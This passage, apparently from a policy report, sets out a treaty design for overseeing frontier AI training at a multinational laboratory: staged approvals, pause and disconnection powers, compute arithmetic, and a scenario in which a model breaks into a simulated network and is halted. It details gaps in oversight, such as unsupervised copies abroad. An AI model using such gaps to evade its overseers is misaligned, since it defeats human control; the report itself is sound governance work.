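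If each country supervised only its own territory, the Dutch regulator would oversee an office building and the Canadian regulator would oversee a backup copy of the model. Only the Finnish regulator would oversee the training, and it could not stop anyone from running the copy in Canada.

The founders might instead set up a joint panel modelled on CERN's, which meets at least twice a year. If the panel met on 15 January and 15 July 2027, the laboratory could start a 90-day training run on 1 February, finish on 1 May, and use the model for more than ten weeks before the panel met again. A 90-day run starting on a random date would have about an even chance of falling entirely between two half-yearly meetings.

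Any party could call an extra meeting, as at CERN, but the regulators would first have to learn that something was wrong. More frequent meetings would help only a little. The Centre for Future Generations proposes quarterly reports to the laboratory's governing board, but a 90-day run could just fit between two reports. Even with monthly meetings, a third of the run could pass before anyone discussed a dangerous result.

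The scheme should therefore follow the progress of the run. Suppose the Finnish centre has 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the run uses:

50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The training run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in less than six days, so its planned size has to trigger the review.

The revised treaty creates a safety authority with five members. The Dutch, Finnish and Canadian regulators appoint one each, and the other two are experts from countries outside the consortium. A fixed share of the laboratory's budget pays for the authority's staff, so the council cannot cut their funding after an unwelcome decision. Testing institutes lend specialists to the authority, and at least one inspector is on duty in Finland throughout the run.

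| Stage | Evidence from the laboratory | Decision and time limit | If the authority refuses or does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Planned computing and sites, expected abilities, security plan, proposed tests and limits | The authority, within 60 days | The laboratory cannot reserve the training cluster; it may revise the plan |
| Start of training | Results from smaller models, final plan for the run, a successful disconnection drill at both data centres | The authority, within 21 days, after visiting both | The operator in Finland keeps the cluster closed to the run |
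| During training | Live logs, daily test results, and a saved copy of the model at each quarter of the planned computing | The duty inspector at once; the authority within 72 hours of each saved copy | Training pauses |
| Internal use | Full tests of the finished model, proposed uses, network connections and users | The authority, within 14 days | The weights stay encrypted, and only approved testers may run them |
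| Release | Final tests, list of recipients, form of release, plan for withdrawing access | The authority, within 30 days; the AI Office keeps its own powers in the EU | No copy goes to anyone, including member governments |

Starting a run, using a model internally or releasing it requires four of the authority's five votes, so the three hosts cannot approve any of these without at least one of the outside experts. But the duty inspector or any member of the authority can pause a run for 72 hours, and three votes can extend the pause to 30 days. After that, the pause ends unless an arbitrator extends it, which limits the damage if two or three governments want to use a pause as leverage.

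Silence does not count as approval at any stage. This avoids the weakness Khan found in OpenAI's plan, but an understaffed authority could hold up the laboratory for months. If the authority misses a deadline, the laboratory can ask the arbitrator to order a decision within ten days. The members would then know that the authority caused the delay and could press for more staff.

Each host also passes a law that requires data-centre operators and electricity companies to carry out the authority's orders. The operators are ordinary companies without immunity, so they could be fined for refusing. All three host-state agreements give advance permission for entry and disconnection, and forbid inspectors to remove the weights. Belfield describes a technical version of this control, in which chips would start a run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. Chips with that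 feature would take years to develop, so the treaty should not depend on them.

Suppose a daily test on day 50 shows the model breaking into a simulated company network without help, which the design file had set as a limit. The duty inspector pauses the run that afternoon, and the operator in Finland disconnects the cluster. The order names the model and all its copies, so it also covers the version saved on day 45, which staff had sent to Canada for further testing. An order that named only the Finnish building would have left that copy running.

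The authority meets by video the next day and extends the pause. Engineers from a testing institute repeat the test and confirm the result. The laboratory closes two network connections and adds a monitor that cuts off the model if it tries to attack another system. On day 64, four members agree that training can resume.

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $2.4 million a day, so the two-week pause costs about $34 million. The planned 90 days would have cost $216 million. Members will notice the difference, and some will complain. But under the half-yearly arrangement, the same result would have appeared on 22 March, almost four months before the next scheduled meeting.

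When training ends, the authority spends another 14 days deciding on internal use. It might let staff use the model to search for software faults, but not to write code for the model's successor until further tests are complete. This stage needs its own decision because existing law is weakest at this point.

The authority can also approve one form of release and refuse another. It might allow companies to send questions to a copy running in Canada but forbid the laboratory to publish the weights. To receive its own copy, a member government must accept the authority's inspectors and its power to order deletion. A government that refuses can still use the model through the laboratory's servers.

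The two reviews after training take at most 44 days. That is a substantial delay for a laboratory competing with private companies, though staff could start on the release file while the authority considered internal use. The time limits are a first estimate. After two or three runs, the members should shorten any that proved too long and extend any where testers regularly had to rush.

The authority can order the laboratory, its members and its licence holders to delete their copies of the model, but a thief will ignore such an order. This is a serious weakness in the scheme, and better drafting cannot remove it. The authority therefore has to consider security when it decides whether training can start. If it thinks a hostile government could steal the finished weights, it should refuse permission even if every other test goes well.

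### What to check in a draft

Someone judging a draft treaty can look for these faults without knowing much about AI:

- The regulator has no right of entry. Find the article on inviolable premises and check whether the director must consent to each visit. Then check the article on archives, since an inspector who can enter the server hall but cannot read the logs will learn very little.
- The host is both sponsor and judge. Find out who appoints the regulator, who pays it and whether a minister can give it instructions. If the ministry that funds the laboratory also controls the regulator, other members and outside experts need votes or at least full access to the evidence.
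- Some sites are in no one's remit. List every place that may hold training chips, weights or backups, including rented servers, partner companies and member governments. Write the name of the responsible regulator beside each one. A blank means that the laboratory could move its riskiest work there.
- The regulator can only ask for a suspension. The draft should use "order" where CERN's 2010 agreement uses "ask". It should also name the person who disconnects the machines and keep the order in force during an appeal.
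- The deadlines are longer than the work. Compare each one with the shortest training run the laboratory could carry out. If the regulator has six months to respond and the run takes three, the laboratory could finish the model before the regulator had to reply.
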